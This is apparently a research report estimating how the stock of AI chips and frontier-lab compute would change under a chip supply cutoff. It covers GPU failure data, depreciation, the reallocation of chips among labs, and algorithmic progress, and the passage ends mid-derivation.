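Newer chips may have more memory errors because they have more memory. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 gigabytes. The rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. A B300 has three times as much memory as those H100s, but newer chips are better at containing an error without going out of service.

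Google publishes no failure rates for its TPUs, but Jouppi and colleagues explain how it handles defective chips. The Ironwood TPU repeats a random sample of its calculations in idle moments to catch wrong answers, which manufacturing flaws or aging silicon can cause. Optical switches then route the system's connections around a faulty unit, and technicians repair it later. Google assumes a six-year life when it calculates its TPUs' carbon emissions, but this planning figure isn't evidence of when they fail.

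### Titan's third year

The fullest public record of a large GPU fleet comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran until 2019. It had 18,688 servers with one Nvidia K20X GPU each. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* reports that Titan at first had one failure every seven days, fewer than the one a day planned for. That is about 0.3 percent of the GPUs a year. Failures began to climb in July 2015, in Titan's third year. At the peak it lost 12 servers a day, an annual rate of 23 percent.

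The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carries the GPU, but the GPU chip itself was sound. Heat and age exposed the defect. Oak Ridge could not easily repair the cards, and Nvidia had stopped making them, so at first it seemed that only some could be replaced. Nvidia and its partners eventually found or built enough to replace about 9,500 cards, half of those in the machine, by July 2017.

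Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed in its Titan supercomputer before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) had one of two errors that often led to replacement, and many of the failures came at around three and a half years. *GPU lifetimes on Titan supercomputer* (2020) reports that the whole fleet ran for more than 100,000 GPU-years. Few of the later replacements failed, so Titan averaged roughly 4 failures per 100 GPU-years over its life. This rate would have been higher if Oak Ridge had not replaced many suspect GPUs before they broke.

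Temperature made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that the risk of failure was lowest there and highest at the top. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke read the survival curves for the bottom third of the cabinets as showing that more than 95 percent of GPUs there lasted three years. After six years, more than 90 percent were still working in the coolest positions and more than 60 percent in the warmest. These six-year figures imply average losses of at most about 2 and 9 percent a year, but they exclude the two thirds of Titan with worse cooling.

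Titan's GPUs were much weaker than an H100 and used far less power, so their failure rates do not apply directly to today's chips. But Titan's failures show that a defect in one product can stay hidden for more than two years and then affect thousands of machines at once. Today's stock consists largely of a few Nvidia, Google and Amazon models, most of them younger than Titan was when its problems began.

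### The claim of a three-year life

A popular claim is that data center GPUs fail after one to three years of heavy use. Shilov reported it from a social media post by an investor, who attributed it to an unnamed AI architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Goedecke, a software engineer, traced the quotation and thinks it came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour for interviews. The architect gave a rough estimate without failure counts, though someone in that job might have had access to them.

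Statements from the companies suggest that chips last longer. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last. Neither statement includes the number of chips that failed. Google's old TPUs may be the survivors of a larger group, and Amazon may have replaced broken A100s from a reserve, as Goedecke concedes.

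Even so, the statements are hard to reconcile with a short physical life. If half of all GPUs failed within two years, and the rest kept failing at that rate, fewer than one in five would still work after five years. Amazon would have had to replace most of its early A100s with new ones, though Nvidia stopped making the chip in 2024. The anonymous estimate is the weakest evidence here, and Titan, the only fleet with complete records, contradicts it.

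The old TPUs are evidence that chips can last, but they add little computing power to the stock. Google introduced its TPU v2 in 2017, and Ironwood's peak speed is 100 times as high. The A100 is also an imperfect guide to how long newer chips will last, because they use more power and produce more heat. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, and the first Blackwells about two.

### Depreciation and economic life

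Much of the public argument about chip lifespans is about accounting. Companies depreciate equipment, which means they spread its price over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three, so assuming a longer life raises the profits a company reports now. By 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had lengthened the assumed life of their servers from three or four years to six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

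The investor Michael Burry considers these periods too long. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). Analysts at Alpine Macro replied that there is still plenty of work for old chips, and that better software had made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at first.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, makes the most detailed case for a short economic life. Newer generations do more computation per watt, so an owner with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing a working chip with a new one. Kshirsagar also notes that the rental price of an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, and that an A100 rented for $1.35.

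Kshirsagar's conclusion that customers were paying little more than the cost of running the chips seems too strong. If an H100 uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 15 cents an hour, a small part of the $2.10 customers paid. Staff, buildings and networks also cost money, but the gap between the power cost and the price is large.

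In a cutoff, owners would lose their main reason to retire working chips, which is to replace them with newer ones. An owner who switched off an A100 would have no Blackwell or Rubin chip to put in its place, and rents would probably rise as demand grew while supply stayed nearly fixed. Chips would therefore be worth running for nearly as long as they physically worked. Oak Ridge retired Titan while it could still run because its successor, Summit, was a better use of money and staff. Without a successor, Titan would have been worth keeping. SiliconANGLE expects chips to do frontier training for two years, then serve users, and finally do less urgent work. That sequence also depends on new chips taking over frontier training, so it would slow or stop in a cutoff.

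For the same reason, estimates of the stock during a cutoff should subtract only physical losses, not chips that have merely reached the end of their accounting lives.

### The survival formula

If the attrition rate stays constant, the stock left after *t* years is

S(*t*) = S₀ · exp(−λ*t*)

where S₀ is the stock when the cutoff begins. With λ at 9 percent, for example, exp(−0.09 × 3) = 0.76, so 76 percent of the computing power would remain after three years.

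| Attrition rate (λ) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 97% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% a year | 91% | 84% | 76% | 64% |
| 20% a year | 82% | 67% | 55% | 37% |

Starting from 40 million H100e, the stock after three years would be about 37, 31 or 22 million H100e.

A loss rate of 3 percent fits the evidence best for the first two years. It is well above the rate of permanent losses seen on Delta and in Titan's early years, which leaves room for chips that run hotter and are used harder. A reasonable high value is 9 percent, which comes from counting every GPU interruption in Meta's run as a permanent failure. The rate would reach 20 percent only if something like Titan's worst period affected the whole world's stock of chips and lasted for years.

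Residual supply would offset some of these losses. At its middle value of about 2 million H100e a year, it would replace everything lost at a 5 percent attrition rate. Even at 20 percent, failures would remove about 7 million H100e in the first year, far less than the 64 million that 2.6-fold growth would have added.

### Where a constant rate goes wrong

Real failure rates change with age. Some chips have manufacturing flaws that appear in the first weeks of use, and most of the serious memory errors on Delta occurred during its testing phase. Few new chips would arrive during a cutoff, so these early failures would soon become rarer. Failures from wear would come later, since the average chip would be only about a year old at the start and would take another two and a half years to reach the age at which many of Titan's GPUs failed.

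If the attrition rate changes over time, the sum of each year's rate replaces λ*t* in the formula. If attrition is 1 percent a year for two years and 15 percent a year after that, the stock would be at 98 percent after two years and 63 percent after five. A constant 9 percent gives almost the same result after five years, but only 84 percent after two. A constant rate based on a fleet's whole life can therefore make a medium cutoff look worse than it would be.

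A shortage of parts would work in the other direction, because repairable faults would turn into permanent losses. If *f* is the yearly rate of faults that need a repair or a part, and *p* is the share that technicians manage to fix, then

λ = *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *f* is 9 percent and two thirds of faults are repaired, attrition is 3 percent. If spare parts ran out completely, attrition would rise to 9 percent even if the fault rate stayed the same. The shortage could affect switches and power supplies as well as accelerators, and one failed power supply can idle eight working GPUs.

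Failures in different machines can also share a cause, as they did on Titan. The formula describes a smooth decline in a large and varied stock, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a lab that depends on a single site filled with one model of chip.

### What operators can do

Running chips more slowly reduces wear. A chip's power use rises roughly with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. Cutting both by 10 percent reduces power use and heat by about 27 percent. But the owner loses computing capacity immediately, while the benefit of longer chip life comes later. Suppose running 10 percent slower halved annual attrition from 9 to 4.5 percent. The slower fleet would do less work each day for the first 2.3 years, and its total work would not catch up until about the fifth year. Slowing down makes sense only for owners who expect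 a very long cutoff, or for chips that are already running too hot.

Better cooling does not slow the chips, and Titan's record suggests that it can make a large difference. Owners could start with the hottest positions in each hall. Handling and air quality seem to matter as well. Microsoft once sealed ordinary servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule on the seabed, and fewer than 1 percent failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that Microsoft credited the nitrogen and the absence of people who bump machines and pull cables. The servers had no GPUs or TPUs, so the result may not fully apply to AI servers.

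Many repairs need no new part. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) gives repair records for the network cards of a large data center operator. Technicians had to replace the card in 3 percent of repairs to cards the operator designed and 7 percent of repairs to cards from a supplier. Removing and reinserting a card fixed the problem 63 percent of the time for the operator's own cards and 39 percent for the supplier's. Accelerators are more complicated than network cards, but loose connections cause faults in them too.

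Software can reduce the disruption from chip failures. Li and colleagues, mainly at Huawei, built a system that lets a large model keep serving users after it loses a processor. Service resumes in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. At Oak Ridge, Zimmer and colleagues changed scheduling on the Titan supercomputer so that the largest jobs got more of the reliable GPUs and small jobs got more of the less reliable ones. In simulation, this raised large jobs' hours on reliable GPUs by a third. A frontier lab could do the same by training on its most reliable machines and using the rest for small experiments.

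When parts run short, operators can repair some broken servers with working parts from others. For example, if ten servers in a cluster of 100 each have one failed GPU out of eight, a training job that requires complete servers can't use any of the ten. But those ten still contain 70 working GPUs, enough to fill eight servers with six GPUs left over, so technicians could reduce the loss to two servers.

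Regrouping working GPUs recovers more capacity in systems that tie more chips together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calculates that a job needing groups of 64 working GPUs can lose access to 6 percent of the fleet when 0.1 percent of GPUs fail, because almost every failure hits a different group. Combining working GPUs from incomplete groups into complete ones would recover most of that capacity.

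Stripping dead servers for parts takes skilled labor and risks new damage each time a part is moved. It is much harder where the manufacturer has soldered several chips to one board. Even ordinary replacements can be held up by administrative problems. In the Korean cluster, servers with new hardware stayed out of use for hours because nobody had renewed their software licenses. Stripping also works best when servers fail from different causes. If the same component fails everywhere, as it did on Titan, the dead servers contain few working copies of it.

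## How much existing computing power frontier training could take over

Frontier labs could also get more computing power in a cutoff by taking over chips that now do other work. The labs' share of the stock has risen since the end of 2025, which leaves less for them to take.

### What the five largest labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025. The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. The last column is a rough projection.

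| Lab | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Range | End of 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | under 1 |
| Total | 6.1 | | about 18 |

The total of 6.1 million H100e was 38 percent of the operating stock if chips take one quarter to install, and 51 percent if they take two. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies do not say how they divide chips between the lab and other work.

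OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has since grown faster than the world's stock of it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in late 2026 and OpenAI's threefold, while world capacity grew 2.6-fold. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, up from 1.4 in 2025. Spending somewhat overstates the growth in chips. Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter included $5 billion for short-term capacity, at much higher prices than multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on a company filing.

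The projection assumes that OpenAI's computing power grew a little more than threefold in 2026 and Anthropic's about fourfold. It also assumes that the computing power of DeepMind and Meta's lab grew as fast as the total stock, and it leaves out the chips that SpaceX leases to others. The five labs would then use about 18 million of the 40 million H100e in the baseline, or 45 percent. About 4 million of the rest are in China, so the labs would already have half of the stock they could hope to use. The projection could easily be wrong by several million H100e.

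Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. His forecast depends on the two companies getting half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, with chips that do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. If Taiwanese supply stopped, those chips would not arrive, and the two labs could increase their share only by taking chips from others.

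### Who uses the rest

Google and Meta run many accelerators for work unrelated to frontier AI. Meta's recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees, used about half of its 1.7 million operating H100e at the end of 2025, by the central estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation, with about half assigned to its cloud business and perhaps another fifth to internal work outside DeepMind, such as advertising, search and maps. Meta's recommender systems and Google's internal work outside DeepMind together used about 1.6 million H100e, a tenth of the world's stock.

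Meta would be reluctant to give its recommender chips to its AI lab. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, and managers credit AI recommendations with much of the recent rise in the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. In an emergency, Meta could still switch to smaller recommender models and accept some loss of revenue.

Cloud customers use much of the remainder. Epoch AI says they probably include smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, and firms working on images, audio, biology or robotics, but it has not measured how much computing power each group has.

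### R&D compute and inference

A lab could also speed up training by moving its own chips from inference to R&D. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates inference's share at 40 percent. Anthropic uses an even smaller share for inference. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

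These splits limit the possible gain. A lab with an even split would raise its R&D compute by 50 percent if it moved half of its inference chips to R&D, and by 100 percent if it moved them all. If R&D already had two thirds of the chips, the same moves would raise its compute by only 25 and 50 percent. Moving inference chips would lose the lab customers and the revenue that pays for its chips, so it would probably keep a substantial share of them on inference.

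A lab does not control all the chips that run its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI cannot assign to research. Those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own total. Cloud companies also serve some of Anthropic's customers, which used about 10 percent of Anthropic's total computing power in 2025.

Labs could also free up computing power within R&D. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of its models, according to Epoch AI. By postponing experiments, a lab could train one large model without new chips, but it would then know less about how to build the next one.

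### Renting chips from other companies

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, shows how quickly a large block of chips can move from one company to another. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that SpaceX would provide the site's entire capacity within the month. Its more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs equal about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly a quarter of the total Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX could spare them because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026).

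Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Taiwanese supply stopped, SpaceX could take the chips back within three months for its own lab or for a customer willing to pay more.

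Labs and cloud companies already pay high prices for chips they can have quickly. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they provide about 280,000 H100e for $4.50 per H100e-hour, about twice the rental price of an H100 in December 2025. Few smaller developers could pay that much for long, so a lab with enough revenue could outbid them when their contracts ended.

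Large blocks of available chips were hard to find in 2026, even with new supply arriving. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that both labs were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, each enough for roughly 20,000 to 30,000 H100e, or about a tenth of Colossus 1. Long contracts cover much of the rest of the market, and deals like OpenAI's typically run five years. A lab could pay another customer to give up its chips early, but that customer would ask a very high price in a cutoff because it couldn't replace them.

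### Cloud companies with labs of their own

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic while developing competing models. Anthropic told investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has begun leasing data centers more directly to rely less on these suppliers, but if Taiwanese supply stopped, it would still need chips to put in those data centers.

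If Google assigned DeepMind every accelerator it had in operation, the lab would have at most 2.2 times the computing power it had at the end of 2025. Meta could give its lab about 1.9 times the lab's existing computing power from the chips the company owned. Both companies would have to shut down profitable businesses to reach those limits. Google would also have to take chips from Anthropic, one of its cloud customers, which would increase DeepMind's computing power but not the five labs' total.

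OpenAI faces less of this competition for the capacity it rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, since neither has a frontier lab. Both could still raise prices when contracts came up for renewal.

### What the US government could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept orders for national defense and to fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. The government could use these powers to order a cloud company to run a defense agency's training job ahead of its commercial work. The act protects a company that complies from liability to the customers it has to turn away.

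The order would have to serve national defense, which the act defines broadly to include energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. A lab's wish to train a better commercial model would not be enough, but a defense contract for the same model might be. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption to that market.

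The act does not let the government confiscate accelerators. Congress let its original requisition power expire in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government also has to pay for what it orders, and it cannot use the act to direct a foreign company's data centers abroad. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. Congress could pass a stronger law in a major war, so these limits apply mainly to the first weeks or months.

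A government could gather chips faster than the market could, because it could override long contracts. But this might not help frontier training, because a government at war would want accelerators for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons design, and the labs' large, well-connected sites would be the obvious place to get them.

### Chips that do not fit the job

A lab that obtained a million more H100e might not be able to train a model proportionally faster. Programs written for Nvidia GPUs do not run well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips until engineers rewrite and tune the parts that control the hardware. Anthropic uses all three, as well as AMD's GPUs. Forlini reports that Anthropic's software for dividing work among them took "years of significant investment to build". OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, so it would need longer than Anthropic to make good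 use of a large block of TPUs.

Even a lab with suitable software would usually keep a single training run on one type of chip, because in a mixed run the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step. It could use other types of chip for experiments or inference, and move the better chips from those jobs into training.

Chips that now serve users may also be less suitable for training. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company trains frontier models on "premium hardware" and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She did not name the cheaper chips, and they may be the same chips it trains on, since the newest GPUs are often the cheapest per unit of work. OpenAI's *the full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes training, inference and AI agents as needing different chips, networks and software.

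Older chips are harder to use because they have less memory. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's internal numbers, or parameters, so a model with one trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. That would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, but only 56 B300s. Spreading the model over more chips means they have to exchange more data.

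Chips exchange data much more slowly between servers than within one. Each of the eight H100s in a server can send about 450 gigabytes a second to the others, while a typical connection to another server carries about 50. A cloud company that rents out single servers may have installed even slower connections. Its chips would be useful for small experiments but could slow down a large training run.

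### Training across several data centers

A lab that took over chips from many users would have them spread across many sites. To train one model at two sites, engineers can put a full copy at each. Each copy learns from different data, and after every step the sites exchange and average the changes to the model. For a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, the changes come to 2 terabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send over a link of one terabit per second. If the calculations took 10 seconds per step and the chips then waited for the exchange, they would be idle more than 60 percent of the time.

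Faster links reduce the wait, as does continuing to calculate during the exchange. The sites can also exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site takes hundreds of steps by itself before its changes are averaged with those from the other sites. With one exchange every 100 steps, the wait in the example would fall to an average of 0.16 seconds per step. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

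Frontier labs have already trained models this way across a few large sites. Google used several data centers to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In late 2025, Microsoft connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that customers could train on both together. These companies had similar chips at each site and fast private links between sites. A lab taking over chips at short notice could not count on having either.

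Training over ordinary internet connections has worked only at a much smaller scale. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips were computing 83 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a frontier run uses hundreds or thousands of times as many chips to train a much larger model.

Scattered chips are more useful for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so a lab can do it at any site with enough memory to hold the model. The site sends back mostly text, which takes little bandwidth, and needs an updated copy of the model only occasionally. Labs that spend much of their training compute on this stage could therefore make better use of older and more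 distant chips.

### One training run on a million H100s

One million H100s would be enough for a very large training run. At 16-bit precision, an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that for 90 days, they perform

10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3 405B, so this run would be about 80 times as large. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which SpaceX's AI lab released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶, a sixth of this run. Labs seldom publish these figures now, and they have probably trained larger models since. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data after early 2025. At that rate of growth from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about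 4 to 6 × 10²⁷ operations, somewhat more than the example run.

A million H100s would be only 2.5 percent of the baseline stock and about a sixth of what OpenAI probably uses, so the larger labs could do a run of this size early in a cutoff with the chips they already use. Keeping up the earlier growth would be much harder. After two more years of growth at four to five times a year, a 90-day run would need 16 to 25 million H100s, about as much computing power as all five labs now use together, or more. Training for 180 days would halve the number of chips needed but delay the model by three months.

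### A gain that comes only once

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If the stock of chips were fixed, a small lab could match one of those years of growth by raising its share of the stock from 2 to 8 percent. A second quadrupling would take 32 percent of the stock, and a third would take more than all of it. OpenAI could hardly quadruple even once, because it would need about 24 million H100e, two thirds of all the AI computing power outside China.

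The labs as a group have still less room to grow. If they use a share *s* of the available stock and take over a fraction *f* of the rest, their computing power is multiplied by

1 + *f* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The table shows this gain for different values of *s* and *f*, with the months of fourfold annual growth that it would replace.

| Part of the remaining stock taken over | Labs already use 25% | Labs already use 50% | Labs already use 75% |
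|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.3× (2.3 months) | 1.1× (0.8 months) | 1.03× (0.3 months) |
| One quarter | 1.75× (4.8 months) | 1.25× (1.9 months) | 1.08× (0.7 months) |
| One half | 2.5× (7.9 months) | 1.5× (3.5 months) | 1.17× (1.3 months) |
| All of it | 4× (12 months) | 2× (6 months) | 1.33× (2.5 months) |

The middle column fits a cutoff beginning in January 2027. Taking over one quarter of the remaining stock seems a reasonable middle estimate for the first year. That would provide about 4.5 million H100e, equal to 16 deals the size of Colossus 1, and replace about two months of growth. One tenth is a reasonable low estimate if most customers keep their contracts. Taking over half would probably require government orders.

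A later cutoff would leave the labs less computing power to take over from others, because they would already have a larger share. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five.

Moving chips from inference would increase R&D compute further. If a lab that split its chips evenly between R&D and inference obtained 25 percent more chips and moved half of its inference capacity to R&D, it would have 1.25 × 1.5 ≈ 1.9 times as much R&D compute. That would replace five to six months of growth at a rate of fourfold per year. Moving the remaining inference capacity a year later would increase R&D compute by only another third and leave the lab with no chips to serve its users.

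## How far better algorithms can stretch fixed hardware

Labs improve their models by adding computing power and by finding better ways to use it. A cutoff would stop most of the growth in computing power, but researchers could keep improving their methods. How fast the methods would improve is very uncertain, because researchers find better ones largely by running experiments on the same chips.

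### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, and a year later it can reach the same performance with a third of the computation. It could repeat the run in 30 days, or use all 90 days to get a model as good as the old method would have produced on 300,000 H100s. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so it has tripled without the lab buying any chips.

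Growth in chip capacity and gains from better algorithms multiply. If a lab's chip capacity grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold. If its chip capacity stopped growing and its algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the lab would still advance, but it would need about 27 months to make what used to be one year's progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, defines algorithmic progress broadly as anything that lets a lab train an equally good model with less computation, including cleaner training data. Ho suspects that better data may account for most of the gain, but is not yet convinced that the numbers support this.

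### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of models. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year.

Most newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a sixfold estimate from late 2025. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The highest estimate, 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per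 Year* looks at how much less computation later models needed to match earlier ones.

Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one, partly because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation, but that 3 percent leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. A lab cannot get the same saving on a model better than any that exists. Distillation probably does not explain all of the measured progress, since Ho notes that progress is still very fast in some studies that exclude distilled models.

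The data behind all these numbers are poor. Since 2024, labs have published little about the computation they use, and Ho reports that if one objection to his earlier work is right, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The calculations below start from 3.5-fold growth a year, toward the cautious end of the range.

### Two changes behind most of the gains

Algorithms improved while computing power was growing fast, and some of that progress may have depended on the growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by rebuilding the history of language models on a small scale. They began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more computation it then needs to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor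 of two. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Ho's 2024 study had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

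The second change that pays off more at larger scale is the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022. Labs had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and correcting the balance was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. The two changes together give about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold that the researchers could reconstruct. Because gains multiply, they compare them in logarithms:

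log 1,300 ÷ log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gains. If computing power stopped growing, labs would keep the advantage these changes already give them, but that advantage would stop growing too. The next such change could also become harder to find, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power, including those from semiconductor supply chains, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

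The 88 percent figure rests on a very long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10²², more than 100,000 times as much. The two changes still make up most of the gains even if the measured difference in slope is wrong by a quarter. But engineers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and have little experience with large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and everything after 2023, including models that reason at length before they answer. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

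There is another reason not to read the 88 percent as the share of progress that a cutoff would remove. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods that favor large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they already have.

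### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built a simple model of what happens when computing power grows more slowly. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computation used for training and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to

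d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here *E* is experimental compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. This gives

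growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

If a lab's computing power grows half as fast, its algorithms eventually improve half as fast too. Both parts of effective compute have then slowed, so the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years.

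The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same training methods and differ only in scale. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as it should if the model is right. The test did not cover the more controversial assumption that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute and not on who does the research.

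### Progress with experimental compute held fixed

Whitfill and colleagues study slower growth, while a cutoff would bring growth close to zero. Their equation can handle this case too. If *E* is constant, *A* starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is *g*, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *g* · *A*^(1−β)

Moving *A* to the left side and integrating gives (*A*^β − 1) ÷ β = *gt*, and so

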